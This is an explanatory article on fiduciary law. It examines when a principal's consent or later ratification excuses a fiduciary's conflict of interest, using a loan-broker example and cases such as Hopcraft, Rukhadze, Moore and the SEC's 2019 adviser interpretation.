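# Informed consent to a fiduciary's conflicts of interest when the principal cannot understand the disclosure

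## What is a fiduciary, and what does a principal's consent change?

A fiduciary is someone who must, by law, act loyally for another person, the principal, within an entrusted role. Trustees, company directors, lawyers, agents and many financial advisers are fiduciaries. Depending on the field, the principal may be called a client, beneficiary or patient. The fiduciary's central obligation is the duty of loyalty, which requires serving the principal's interests rather than the fiduciary's own or a third party's. A conflict of interest is a personal interest, or a duty to someone else, that could pull the fiduciary's judgment away from the principal's interests.

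English and American courts forbid fiduciaries to act under a conflict of interest unless the principal gives informed consent. This consent is valid only if the fiduciary has first disclosed the material facts, meaning those that would reasonably affect the principal's decision. A problem arises when the principal cannot understand the disclosure. Clients of brokers and lawyers have long been in that position, and so are people who rely on an AI system that knows far more than they do.

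### A broker with two lenders

Suppose a borrower needs £8,000 for five years, and a broker agrees to act for her and find the loan that suits her best. Lender A would charge 7 per cent a year and pay the broker a commission of £80. Lender B would charge 8 per cent and pay the broker £400. With equal monthly repayments, B's loan would cost the borrower about £230 more in total than A's. The broker has a conflict of interest as soon as both offers are available, even if the broker then recommends Lender A.

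In a very similar English case, *Hurstanger v Wilson*, which the UK Supreme Court reviewed at length in *Hopcraft v Close Bros Ltd* (2025), a broker arranged an £8,000 loan for a substantial fee and also took £240 from the lender. The lender's paperwork told the borrowers only that "in certain circumstances" it paid commission to brokers. The Court of Appeal held that the broker owed the borrowers a duty of loyalty and had breached it, because nobody had told them the amount.

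The borrower can do little to protect herself by contract or supervision. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, traces her position to an agency problem, which arises when one person engages another to take discretionary actions that the first cannot fully observe. She cannot write instructions for every feature a loan might have, and a broker without discretion would be of little use to her. Nor can she check the broker's work, because she lacks the skill she went to the broker for. She can learn little from the outcome, because a high interest rate may come from a self-interested broker or from her own credit record. Performance pay helps only in part. In Sitkoff's example, an estate agent on a 5 per cent commission has no reason to put in $100 of extra effort to raise a sale price by $1,000, because the agent's share of the gain is $50.

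Fiduciary law lets the broker choose freely, but the borrower can later ask a court to examine whether the choice served her interests. Sitkoff regards the deterrent effect of this review as the functional core of fiduciary law.

Not everyone who arranges a loan is a fiduciary, however. In *Hopcraft*, three customers bought cars on credit that the dealers arranged, and the lenders paid the dealers commissions that the customers knew little or nothing about. One commission was £1,650.95, or 55 per cent of that customer's total interest and fees. The UK Supreme Court held that the dealers owed no duty of loyalty, since they were sellers with an obvious interest in closing a sale. The judges' press summary, *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025), explains that an offer to find the best deal is not an offer to act altruistically. (The customer with the large commission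 won instead under a consumer credit statute on unfair relationships.) In English law, the duty comes from the fiduciary's express or implied undertaking to put self-interest aside, and the court described the principal's vulnerability as "a consequence and not a cause" of the relationship.

American courts put more weight on dependence. Sitkoff cites *Burdett v. Miller*, in which a federal appeals court treated an investment adviser as a fiduciary partly because the client could not monitor the expertise he claimed. The two approaches differ less than this suggests, since that adviser had also invited the client's reliance by presenting himself as trustworthy. The broker with two lenders has expressly agreed to act for the borrower and would be a fiduciary in either country.

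### Two rules that do not depend on harm

Two rules protect the duty of loyalty. Under the no-conflict rule, fiduciaries must not put themselves where their own interest may conflict with their duty to the principal. Under the no-profit rule, they must not profit from their position. The principal's informed consent lifts either rule. A broker who chooses between the lenders without disclosing that the commission from Lender B is higher breaks the no-conflict rule. A broker who secretly keeps the commission breaks the no-profit rule, even if it is the £80 from Lender A, whose loan was better.

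Neither rule requires the principal to prove harm. The UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025) concerned men who had diverted a business opportunity from the firms to which they owed loyalty. They argued that they should not have to hand over profits they could have made without a breach. All seven justices rejected the argument, three of them on their own reasoning. In the majority's view, the profit belongs to the principal from the moment the fiduciary makes it, and the rule exists to deter disloyalty, so it does not matter whether the fiduciary could have made the profit without a breach. Judges can let the fiduciary keep part of the profit for work and skill. A principal who wants compensation for a loss, however, must prove the loss.

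The loan example shows why courts take the broker's profit as well as compensating the borrower. If a broker who steered her to Lender B had to repay only her £230 loss, he would keep £170 of the commission, more than double what Lender A would have paid him. Having to surrender the whole £400 removes the reason to steer. It also gives a broker who hopes to keep some of the money a reason to disclose the commission and ask for her consent, which Sitkoff regards as one of the main purposes of the remedy. The incentive is weaker for a broker who expects the borrower never to find out, and Sitkoff notes that this is partly why American courts now award punitive damages in egregious cases.

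### What consent changes and what it leaves in place

Suppose the broker tells the borrower about both commissions and explains how they might affect the recommendation, and she agrees that the broker may take Lender B's. Her consent makes lawful what would have been a breach, and the broker may keep the £400. This is the effect of section 8.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's influential 2006 summary of American law. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* paraphrases the section as also requiring the agent to have acted in good faith, disclosed the material facts and dealt fairly with the principal.

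The broker must still act in good faith and deal fairly after the borrower consents. In *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors Under the Law of Agency*, a paper sponsored by the fund manager Federated Investors, Sitkoff (2013) considers an adviser who takes money from the provider of a product the client buys. To escape liability, the adviser must show that they fully disclosed the payment and the relationship behind it, and that they obtained the client's consent in good faith. The adviser must also have recommended and bought the product in the client's best interests, without regard to the payment.

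The borrower who consents to the commission allows the broker to take money from Lender B, but she does not agree to worse advice. If B's loan costs £230 more and has no advantage to offset that, a broker who recommends it to earn the commission is in breach despite her consent.

The duty of care also survives the borrower's consent. It requires the skill and diligence of a reasonable broker, so a broker who misreads B's early repayment terms is responsible for the mistake, whatever the borrower agreed to about commissions. The two sides may change the standard of care, but that takes a separate agreement.

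A principal cannot waive some protections. No consent can authorise a fiduciary to act in bad faith. Sitkoff gives two reasons. First, fully informed and sophisticated principals would hardly ever give up that protection, and most principals in trust and agency relationships are neither. Second, outsiders need to know what they are dealing with when an arrangement is called a trust or an agency. If a person hands over property and lets the recipient do anything at all with it, the transaction is a gift rather than a trust.

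### Hiring an agent, limiting the role, permitting a conflict

A borrower may say yes to a broker in three senses, and DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, argues that courts and lawyers need to distinguish them. DeMott was the Reporter, or lead drafter, of the Restatement (Third) of Agency.

The borrower may agree to have an agent, someone who acts on her behalf and subject to her control, but that does not mean she accepts everything the agent may later do. An agent's duty of loyalty arises only in such a relationship. Customers of the travel site Priceline once named a price for a hotel room, and the company secretly kept the difference when it could supply the room for less. A federal appeals court held that Priceline was not their agent, because they had no control over the process after bidding, and so it owed them no agent's duty to disclose the margin.

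The borrower and the broker may also agree to limit the broker's role. The broker might undertake to search only a panel of five lenders, or to stop work once she signs. Such an agreement can bind the borrower even if the broker held back material information when making it. DeMott gives the example of an auction house that had catalogued a painting as a Theodore Rousseau. The house privately promised a doubtful bidder that he could return the picture if an expert rejected the attribution, and did not tell the owners. He won, an expert rejected the attribution, and he returned the painting. The owners lost their case because their contract gave the house sole discretion to cancel a sale over doubts about authenticity. The court read that clause as covering the secret promise too, and held that the house's conduct fell outside its duty of loyalty.

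Permission for a particular conflict has stricter requirements. The fiduciary must disclose the material facts, and the principal must actually be willing to allow that conduct or a specified type of conduct. DeMott compares this to consent in personal injury law, where agreeing to a fist fight does not mean agreeing to have a finger bitten off. A borrower who lets her broker take a commission from Lender B has not permitted the broker to sell B her financial records.

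These differences give fiduciaries a reason to write a conflict into the definition of their role. A contract that reads "we recommend only lenders that pay us" might count as a limit on the role, which needs no full disclosure, or as a request to permit a conflict, which does. DeMott regards using such clauses to narrow loyalty as more controversial than using them to adjust ordinary duties of performance.

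### Consent before the act, ratification after it

Consent comes before the fiduciary acts, while ratification is approval given afterwards. The law treats a ratified act as if the principal had authorised it from the start. According to the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for American federal courts, ratification requires a conscious decision to approve, made with full knowledge of the relevant events. In the loan example, the broker takes £400 from Lender B without telling the borrower, admits it six months later, and the borrower says the broker may keep it.

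Consent and ratification count only if the principal actually gave them. DeMott stresses that a fiduciary cannot defend a breach by arguing that the principal would have agreed if asked, that a reasonable principal would have agreed, or that the principal benefited. Otherwise an agent could act disloyally and hope that a good outcome would excuse it. But the borrower has more options when she is asked beforehand. Before she signs, she can still go to Lender A or tell the broker to hand over half the commission. Six months later she has the loan and can only decide whether to complain. Courts also attach separate conditions to ratification after the event.

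### Why the law allows consent at all

Fiduciary duties matter most where the principal cannot judge or supervise the fiduciary's work, but the rule on consent requires the principal to judge whether the fiduciary's conflict of interest is acceptable. A borrower, for example, must judge how much £400 from Lender B is likely to influence the broker's recommendation, and a borrower who could do that would have much less need of a broker.

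The difficulty arises under both the American and the UK accounts of why the duty exists. The UK Supreme Court holds that the duty rests on the broker's undertaking, but it accepts that the people to whom fiduciaries owe the duty are typically vulnerable.

A flat ban on conflicts would avoid the problem, but it would also block some transactions that are good for both sides. Sitkoff gives the example of an adviser who is underwriting a share issue, and so has stock to sell that happens to suit the client. Lender B might be the only lender willing to overlook the borrower's credit record, or its commission might spare her a fee that she would otherwise have to pay upfront. Sitkoff argues that the reason for the ban on self-dealing no longer applies once the principal has given informed consent. The decision also concerns the principal's own affairs. DeMott describes an agent as an extension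 of the principal, and a court that asked what a reasonable borrower would have accepted would be overriding the actual borrower.

The Restatement also argues that a broker with £400 at stake cannot assess disinterestedly whether taking it will do any harm, and so "only the principal can assess the potential impact on the principal's interests". This is hard to dispute as a point about the broker's motive, but much weaker as a point about the borrower's knowledge. She knows what she can afford each month and how much she minds that B is paying the broker. She probably does not know what other borrowers with her record have paid, or which loan the broker would have recommended if both lenders had offered the same commission.

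## What must the principal be told, and must the principal understand it?

Section 8.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency lists what the broker with two lenders must do before the borrower's agreement will protect him. In obtaining consent, an agent must act in good faith, disclose the material facts and otherwise deal fairly with the principal. The consent must also concern either a specific act or transaction, or a specified type of act that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, quotes this rule in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019).

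### The four conditions

A fiduciary must act in good faith when asking for consent as well as in the work that follows. If the broker believes Lender B's loan is wrong for the borrower but asks her to approve his £400 commission anyway, he fails this condition, even if his figures are accurate.

The disclosure condition covers every fact that could reasonably sway the principal's decision, provided that the agent realises this or ought to realise it, so the broker cannot defend himself by saying he thought £400 was too little to mention. Other facts are material too. The borrower cannot tell how strongly the commission influences the broker unless she knows that Lender A would pay him £80, or what that influence might cost her unless she knows that B's loan is about £230 more expensive.

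The requirement of fair dealing covers conduct that impairs the principal's decision even when the disclosure is accurate. The broker might wait until the afternoon when the borrower has to pay a builder, then give her the correct figures and ten minutes to sign. A court could find that he had treated her unfairly even though he had disclosed every material fact.

The fourth condition would let the borrower approve "commissions of up to £400 from any lender on the broker's panel" but not "any arrangement the broker thinks appropriate".

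None of these conditions mentions understanding. A broker who obscures the £400 with jargon may well breach good faith or fair dealing, but one who explains it honestly seems to satisfy the text even if the borrower nods without understanding any of it.

Material facts can include the fiduciary's motives, even where the advice is sound. In *Moore v Regents of the University of California* (1990), John Moore had a rare leukaemia, and his doctor at UCLA, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore, Golde had already arranged to use parts of the spleen for research and did not tell him. Moore travelled from Seattle for follow-up visits over several years, and Golde took blood and other samples each time. The university later patented a cell line grown from Moore's cells, with Golde as an inventor.

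No trial had taken place, so the California Supreme Court had to assume that Moore's account was true. The operation did have a medical purpose. The court nevertheless held that a doctor who asks for consent to treatment must disclose personal interests unrelated to the patient's health, whether in research or in money, that may affect medical judgment. A doctor with such an interest may be tempted to order a procedure that does the patient little good, and the patient is entitled to take that into account. (The court rejected Moore's separate claim that the researchers had taken his property.)

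### The principal who does not wish to know

Under section 8.06, an agent need not disclose a fact if the principal has indicated that she already knows it or does not wish to know it. If the borrower tells the broker that she doesn't care what the lenders pay him as long as the money arrives by Friday, he need not tell her about the £400, and her consent to his taking it can still be valid.

This exception is defensible because people hire agents partly to save themselves trouble, and a law that forced a principal to hear details she had declined would treat her as incapable of running her own affairs. But she must express her wish not to hear them, so the broker cannot infer it from her silence or from a document she never opened. He must still act in good faith and deal fairly, and her consent must still concern a specified act or type of act.

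The weakness of this exception is that the principal declines the information without knowing what she is giving up. A borrower who supposes that commissions are about £80 may see no point in hearing more, but might have listened closely if she had guessed £400. The broker knows the actual figure and has a reason to encourage her lack of interest. If he could print "the client does not wish to know" in his standard terms, the exception would apply to every client.

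The exception also does not help a broker whose borrower listened to everything but could not understand it, because failing to understand is different from declining to listen.

### Why general permission is not enough

A broad advance release from the duty of loyalty is unlikely to be enforceable, according to a comment to section 8.06 that the SEC also quotes. The release may not reflect an adequately informed judgment, and if it were effective, the agent could exploit the position in ways the principal could not have foreseen when she signed. A principal who instead approves particular transactions, or a specified type of conduct, has "a focused opportunity to assess risks that are more readily identifiable".

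Contract law is less strict than this, as the case of the doubtful Rousseau painting showed. DeMott also discusses *Reale v Sotheby's*, in which a collector consigned his coins to an auction house under a contract that gave it complete discretion over consulting experts. The house consulted a man the collector intensely disliked. The collector said he had told the house to keep this man away from the sale, but the court held that the house did not even have to tell the collector about the consultation.

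DeMott offers several reasons for treating permission to be disloyal more strictly. Most principals expect loyalty from their agents and are vulnerable when they do not get it. Disloyalty betrays the principal's interests, which is worse than the disappointment of an ordinary broken contract. DeMott also contrasts this permission with authority to make contracts, which remains in effect and can later bind the principal to a deal she would by then prefer to avoid. Permission to be disloyal covers only the conduct she had in mind, or conduct substantially the same.

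Courts sometimes find consent even where the agent disclosed nothing. A photographer who specialised in baby pictures chose a stock agency as her exclusive licensing representative, then sued it for taking baby pictures from other photographers. The court held that she had impliedly consented, because a stock agency needs many images of the same subject to offer its customers a choice, and she knew how the business worked. New York's highest court reasoned similarly about estate agents in *Rivkin v Century 21 Teran Realty*. A firm may act for rival bidders on one property through different members of staff, because buyers know that firms do this. But a single agent who bids for two clients on the same property must tell each of them and get each one's consent, because one agent cannot negotiate the best price for both.

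In these cases, common knowledge of how a trade works takes the place of disclosure, but only for facts that are commonly known. The borrower may well know that lenders pay brokers, but she is very unlikely to know that one of her two lenders pays five times as much as the other.

### Partial disclosure in *Hopcraft*

The disclosures to the car buyers in *Hopcraft* ranged from nothing to a warning that a commission might exist. The sums below come from the UK Supreme Court's judgment and its press summary.

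| Purchase | Commission to the dealer | Share of the credit | What the buyer's documents disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy Hopcraft, 2014 | £183.26 | 2.2% | Nothing |
| Marcus Wrench, 2015 | £179.85 | 3% | A commission "may be payable", amount on request |
| Marcus Wrench, 2017 | £408.98 | 4.7% | The same |
| Andrew Johnson | £1,650.95 | 25% | The same, plus a dealer's document |

Ms Hopcraft, a 22-year-old student nurse, borrowed £8,280 towards a used Fiat. The trial judge recorded her doubt that knowing about the commission would have changed her decision to buy that car. According to a barrister's case note, Hailsham Chambers' *Hopcraft v Close Brothers Ltd*, she would have shopped around if she had known. Both can be true, because a commission can be material to the choice of loan without affecting the decision to buy the car.

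Mr Wrench, a postman, was given slightly more information. The clause about commission was in a separate set of terms that he did not sign, and the agreement he did sign drew his attention to a different, unrelated clause. Under section 8.06 the agent must disclose unless the principal declines to hear, whereas Mr Wrench would have had to ask.

Even if Mr Wrench had asked about the commission on his 2017 purchase and been told it was £408.98, he would not have known that the dealer earned more by charging him a higher interest rate. The lender let the dealer set the rate anywhere between 3.25 and 8.25 per cent, and £299.60 of the commission depended in part on how far the rate exceeded the minimum. The dealer chose 4.32 per cent. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, banned commissions linked to the interest rate in this way in motor finance from 2021.

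Mr Johnson agreed to the same terms as Mr Wrench, so the same sentence about a possible commission covered payments of about £180 and about £1,650. He also signed a document in which the dealer said it might receive a commission and offered products from "a select panel of lenders", but the lender, FirstRand, had a right of first refusal on the dealer's customers.

None of the buyers could rely on the fiduciary rules about consent, because the dealers owed them no duty of loyalty. The UK Supreme Court noted that a dealer had an obvious interest as seller, counted by statute as the lender's agent in those negotiations, and had no authority to make a contract for the customer. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reports that the judges compared the dealer to a waiter recommending a wine, a sales assistant commenting on a garment and a search engine. The Court of Appeal had given weight to the customers'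 trust and vulnerability, but Lord Reed, the Supreme Court's president, replied that the duty of loyalty "is not a form of consumer protection", according to Legal Futures' *Supreme Court finds for lenders on motor finance*.

Not every specialist accepts this for all three buyers. Peter Watts, of the University of Auckland, agrees that nobody undertook to promote Ms Hopcraft's interests, but finds Mr Wrench's case less clear because the dealer's promise to him was oral and perhaps offhand. In Mr Johnson's case, Watts is inclined to think that the relationship was fiduciary and that the commission went far beyond reasonable pay. The court left some room for a different result where the service is only credit broking, accepting that a broker's work can, on particular facts, imply a duty to avoid conflicts. The broker in the loan example has no car to sell and has agreed to act for the borrower.

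In *Hurstanger*, the Court of Appeal had recognised that a fiduciary's vague mention of commission could be enough to make the payment no longer secret, so that the lender had not paid a bribe, but still too little for informed consent. The UK Supreme Court rejected this view and said that the same standard applies to both questions. Unless the fiduciary discloses all the material facts and the principal gives fully informed consent, the fiduciary must account for the profit, and the lender that paid it is liable for the same amount. Hailsham Chambers notes that these remarks were not necessary to the decision, since the dealers were not fiduciaries, so later courts will find them persuasive but not strictly binding.

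The UK Supreme Court said that what counts as full disclosure depends on the circumstances. The Court of Appeal had held that the customers could consent only if they knew the amount of the commission, according to a summary by Gough Square Chambers. It is hard to imagine how a private borrower could weigh a commission without some idea of its size.

Mr Johnson won on other grounds. Section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 allows a court to reopen a credit agreement if the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair. Failing to disclose a commission does not by itself make the relationship unfair. The UK Supreme Court relied on the size of the commission and on the false impression that the dealer was choosing from a panel. Mr Johnson's failure to read any of the documents counted against him, but only slightly, because he was commercially unsophisticated, the relevant statements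 were not prominent, and a lender could hardly expect such a customer to have read and understood the detail. Reading the documents would not have revealed the right of first refusal anyway. FirstRand had to pay him the commission with interest.

A statute about unfairness allowed the judges to consider what this particular customer was likely to understand, even though he had no fiduciary.

### The SEC's rule on understanding

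American investment advisers are fiduciaries under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The SEC's 2019 interpretation of their duties addresses a client's understanding more directly than the Restatement does. The SEC says the interpretation confirms and clarifies existing duties without creating new ones, and applies it to automated "robo-advisers" as well as human advisers.

An adviser must eliminate, or fully and fairly disclose, every conflict that might incline it, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that is not disinterested. The disclosure must be specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and decide whether to accept it. The SEC would not accept a statement that an adviser has "conflicts", or that it has "other clients", unless the adviser also explains how it will handle conflicts between them. The SEC also restricts the use of "may", the word that was also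 a problem in *Hopcraft*. An adviser may use it for a conflict that could arise but must disclose an existing conflict as a fact. In one enforcement case, the Robare Group told clients that it might receive a certain kind of compensation when it already had an arrangement to receive it. A long list of every imaginable conflict, however unlikely, can hide the real ones just as well.

Some clients need more explanation than others. An adviser can describe a conflict to a pension fund in more technical terms than to a private saver, because the fund can analyse conflicts that would baffle the saver.

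Some firms objected to the word "informed" because it seemed to make an adviser's compliance depend on a client's state of mind. The SEC replied that an adviser need not determine whether a particular client understood the disclosure, as long as it designs the disclosure so that the client is "in a position to be able to understand" it. Consent can also be implicit, so a client who stays with an adviser after receiving its brochure may have consented. SEC-registered advisers had about 41 million client accounts at the end of 2018, so a duty to test each client's comprehension would have been an enormous undertaking.

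The rule does not let an adviser rely on a client's consent if it knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that the client had failed to grasp "the nature and import of the conflict". The client's confusion does not defeat the consent if the adviser could not reasonably have noticed it. One drawback is that advisers have a reason not to ask clients whether they have understood, because an adviser who learns that they have not cannot rely on their consent. This incentive is weaker because the rule also covers what the adviser ought to have known, but how much weaker depends on what an adviser who deals with clients only through forms should notice.

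Some conflicts may be too complex to explain to a client. In its 2018 draft, the SEC proposed that an adviser could not accept consent if the material facts could not be fully and fairly disclosed. The Consumer Federation of America supported this, while Allianz Global Investors said it had never encountered such a conflict. The SEC dropped the general statement but recognised that disclosure to private clients about complex or extensive conflicts may be hard to make both specific and understandable. In that case, it said, the adviser should eliminate the conflict or reduce it until full disclosure and informed consent are possible.

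Under this rule, a fiduciary who reduces a conflict still needs the principal's consent, but the conflict becomes small or simple enough for consent to work. Suppose Lender B paid the loan broker a base commission, a bonus once he had placed fifty loans in a quarter, and a share of the profit on loans that ran to term. He might struggle to explain what one more loan was worth to him. If he instead arranged to take a flat £100 from whichever lender the borrower chose, he could explain it in a sentence and would lose most of his reason to steer her.

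An adviser must still act in the client's best interest after the client validly consents to a conflict, and the SEC does not let any client, however sophisticated, sign a blanket waiver of all conflicts.

### *Arleen Hughes*

Much of this goes back to a 1948 SEC decision about Arleen Hughes, an investment adviser who was also a securities dealer. She advised clients on purchases of securities that she sold them from her own account. The SEC reaffirmed that a fiduciary may not deal with the principal as an adverse party without the principal's informed consent. Hughes had to disclose all the material facts clearly enough that a client was "fully apprised of the facts" and in a position to consent. An unsophisticated client might need a fuller explanation than an informed investor. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1949.

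Hughes had asked her clients to sign an agreement about her role. The SEC held that this did not discharge her duty, because the record showed that some of them did not understand the agreement and because it left out essential facts. She would have lost because of the omissions even if every client had been an expert. The clients' failure to understand suggests that a signature may not count as consent even when the document is complete.

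The 2019 wording preserves both points but is less strict on advisers. It keeps the phrase "in a position to" give informed consent almost word for word. It turns the finding that some clients did not understand into a rule about what the adviser knew or should have known, and it softens the requirement that clients be "fully apprised" into one about how the disclosure is designed.

### Lawyers: explanation, alternatives and advance waivers

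The disclosure standard for lawyers is more demanding. Rule 1.0(e) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most US states base their own rules, defines informed consent as the client's agreement to a proposed course of conduct after the lawyer has communicated "adequate information and explanation" about its material risks and the reasonably available alternatives. The Restatement requires disclosure of facts, and this rule also requires the lawyer to explain those facts and the client's other options. If the same rule applied to a loan broker, he would have to tell the borrower that she could choose Lender A, ask another broker, or insist that he hand over part of the commission.

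Under the official comment to the rule, a lawyer who does not personally inform the client also bears the risk that the client is inadequately informed and the consent is invalid. For conflicts between clients, the lawyer also needs the consent confirmed in writing, and some conflicts bar the representation even with that consent.

Large law firms often ask new clients for an advance waiver, in which the client agrees that the firm may later act for others whose interests conflict with the client's. The firm cannot disclose the facts of a conflict that does not yet exist, so the client consents to something neither of them can describe. Under the comment to Model Rule 1.7, such a waiver is effective to the extent that the client reasonably understands the material risks it involves. An open-ended waiver is ordinarily ineffective. A waiver is more likely to be effective if the client is an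 experienced user of legal services, particularly if another lawyer advised on the waiver and it covers only unrelated matters.

A principal's sophistication does not make up for a fact the fiduciary left out. The pipe manufacturer J-M had its own general counsel when it hired the law firm Sheppard Mullin to defend it against claims by a group of public bodies. J-M signed a broad waiver of current and future conflicts, but the firm did not tell J-M that it already represented one of those public bodies on employment matters. In 2018, the California Supreme Court held that the waiver was not informed consent to a conflict the firm knew about and had not disclosed.

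English-derived law can require much less explanation, as *Clark Boyce v Mouat* (1993) shows. Mrs Mouat, an elderly New Zealand widow, agreed to mortgage her house so that her son could borrow money. A solicitor acted for both of them. He warned her that she could lose the house if her son did not pay, and urged her to take independent advice, which she declined. The son went bankrupt, and she sued the solicitor's firm.

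The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, rejected her claim. It held that a solicitor could act for both sides with their informed consent, meaning that they knew their interests conflicted and that the solicitor might therefore be unable to tell each of them everything he knew, or to advise one against the interests of the other. It also held that a solicitor need not volunteer an opinion on whether a transaction is wise to a client who is in full command of her faculties and apparently aware of what she is doing.

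Mrs Mouat had to know that she was giving up part of what a solicitor normally provides, but not what he would have told her if he had been free to speak. The judges' concern with whether a client is "apparently aware" resembles the SEC's approach, since both depend on what the professional could see.

### Delivered, understandable or understood

These rules differ in how far the fiduciary must go to inform the principal. One possible standard requires the fiduciary to deliver the facts. A stricter one requires that the facts be understandable to a person like this principal. The strictest requires that this principal understand them, meaning that she could say what the conflict is, how large it is and how it might change the advice she receives.

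The text of section 8.06 comes closest to requiring only delivery, and a principal who does not wish to know the facts can waive even that. Its conditions of good faith and fair dealing raise the standard somewhat, since an agent who deliberately makes the facts hard to understand would struggle to meet them. The SEC adopts the understandable standard and adds part of the strictest one, because an adviser cannot rely on consent when the client's misunderstanding was apparent. The lawyers' rule also fits the understandable standard, since it requires adequate explanation, but its comment on advance waivers comes closer to requiring understanding.

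The UK Supreme Court explained "fully informed consent" mainly in terms of disclosure, though the phrase may sound as if it requires actual understanding. The court did not need to decide what happens when a principal receives all the material facts but misunderstands them. None of the rules requires the fiduciary to test the principal's understanding before accepting her consent.

The difference matters to the borrower. Suppose the broker gives her a twenty-page document in which a table on page seventeen lists "procuration fees" of 1 per cent of the advance from Lender A and 5 per cent from Lender B. If delivery is enough, she has been told the facts, her signature counts as consent, and the broker keeps the £400.

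If the disclosure must be understandable, page seventeen is not enough. He has to tell her in plain terms that B would pay him £400 and A £80, that B's loan would cost her about £230 more, and that he earns £320 extra if she picks the more expensive loan. She might still privately believe that the £400 comes off her debt, but her consent would be valid because he had no way of knowing. If she thanks him for getting her £400 off, he should realise that she has misunderstood, and under the SEC's approach he can no longer rely on her agreement.

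If the borrower must actually understand the conflict, the broker has to ask her to explain it back to him. He bears the risk that she has misunderstood without either of them noticing, and a borrower who regrets the loan has a reason to say she never understood. Some borrowers will be unable to explain the conflict however patiently he goes over it. He could still arrange Lender B's loan for such a borrower if it suited her best, but he would have to pass the £400 on to her.

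## When does approval after the event excuse a breach?

Suppose the broker signed the agreement with Lender B in the borrower's name without her permission, took his £400 and confessed six months later. The borrower tells him not to worry about it. If her answer counts as ratification, it takes effect from the day he signed. She then owes Lender B the repayments and loses her claims against the broker, and he can again claim any fee she had promised him.

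In *Ratification*, DeMott calls the doctrine useful but uneven. It has to respect what the principal really agreed to and be fair to a lender who may not have known that the broker was exceeding his authority. Many of its rules are compromises between these aims.

### What counts as approval

Only the person an agent acted for, or claimed to act for, can ratify what he did, and she must have legal capacity when she ratifies. English law, unlike American law, also requires that she had capacity when the agent acted. If a borrower was too ill to manage her affairs on the day her broker signed for her, an English court would not let her ratify after she recovered.

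The borrower can ratify in words or by conduct. Her silence alone is not approval, even if she knows everything the broker did, but DeMott describes two situations in which a court may infer approval from inaction. In the first, she has let similar loans stand before, so Lender B reasonably takes her failure to object as agreement. In the second, she keeps the benefit of what the broker did.

A principal may keep a benefit for reasons other than approving the breach. In the Colorado case of *Siener v Zeff* (2008), a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without authority, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client applied to the state bar's client protection fund, which paid him $25,000. The other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking the fund's money. The court held that his conduct did not clearly amount to ratification, because he had signed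 nothing stating that accepting the payment would approve what his lawyer had done.

Ratifying the loan need not excuse the broker either. Under section 4.02 of the Restatement, a ratification does not benefit the agent if the principal ratified to avoid a loss. DeMott cites the illustration of an agent who lends the principal's money without authority to someone who then becomes insolvent. The principal treats the loan as valid by filing a claim in the bankruptcy, but can still sue the agent. Likewise, a borrower who has spent the £8,000 on a new roof may keep paying Lender B because she cannot repay the whole sum at once, and her payments would not excuse the broker. A ratification also does not protect an agent who obtained it by misrepresentation.

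### Approving without the facts

Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, a ratification does not bind a principal who did not know the material facts and was unaware that she did not know them.

Suppose a broker received £400 from the lender but tells the borrower only that it was "a small thank-you". If she forgives him while imagining £50, her approval does not bind her, because she did not know the amount and did not realise that her guess was wrong. If he offers to show her the lender's statement and she replies that he can keep whatever it was, she knows that she is missing the figure and approves anyway. She may then be unable to withdraw her approval when she learns the amount.

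A comment to section 4.06 extends this to a principal who knew of facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate but ratified without doing so. According to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*, the Ninth Circuit considered such a case in *Kristensen v Credit Payment Services* (2018). A marketing firm bought lists of phone numbers and sent an unlawful text advertisement, and the plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified the message. The court disagreed because knowing that a firm advertises by text message would not by itself make a reasonable person suspect the firm of breaking the law.

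The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction is stricter, because it requires full knowledge of the relevant events. A juror who took it literally could not find ratification if the borrower had dismissed the lender's statement.

The looser rule has a sound reason behind it. DeMott compares the power to ratify with a financial option, because the principal can wait to see how the deal turns out before deciding whether to adopt it. If deliberate ignorance always released her, the borrower could approve the loan, watch interest rates for a year and then get out of it by pointing to a fact she had chosen not to learn.

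It is less clear how the rule applies to someone who tried to learn the facts but could not understand them. Anyone who hires an expert knows that she is missing something. If that general awareness were enough to make her approval binding, section 4.06 would protect hardly any client. The comment about investigating suggests that her approval binds her only if she had a particular reason to ask a further question. Even on that narrower reading, a borrower is in a weak position if she hears the phrase "procuration fee", realises that she does not know what it means and says yes anyway. She would be better protected if the agent had asked for her consent in advance, because section 8.06 would then apply.

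### Beneficiaries of a trust

A trustee manages property for other people, the beneficiaries. Under section 1009 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most US states have enacted in some form, a trustee is not liable for a breach to a beneficiary who consented to the conduct, ratified the transaction afterwards or released the trustee from liability. A beneficiary who releases the trustee gives up her claim, whether or not she approves of the trustee's conduct. A consent, ratification or release does not protect the trustee if the trustee obtained it by improper conduct, or if the beneficiary did not know her rights or the material facts when she gave it.

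Section 1009 requires more knowledge than section 4.06 does because the beneficiary must also know her rights. Suppose a trustee buys a house from the trust for $260,000 when it is worth $300,000. A beneficiary might know both figures and who the buyer is, but not that she could ask a court to set the sale aside. A release she signed without knowing this would not protect the trustee. A valid release would cover only her own claim, so another beneficiary could still sue.

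However, a trustee may not need approval if the beneficiary misses the deadline to sue. Under section 1005, she has one year from the date the trustee sent her a report that adequately disclosed a potential claim and told her about the time limit. States can change this period, and Florida allows six months. A report is adequate if it gives her enough information to know of the potential claim, or if it should have led her to inquire.

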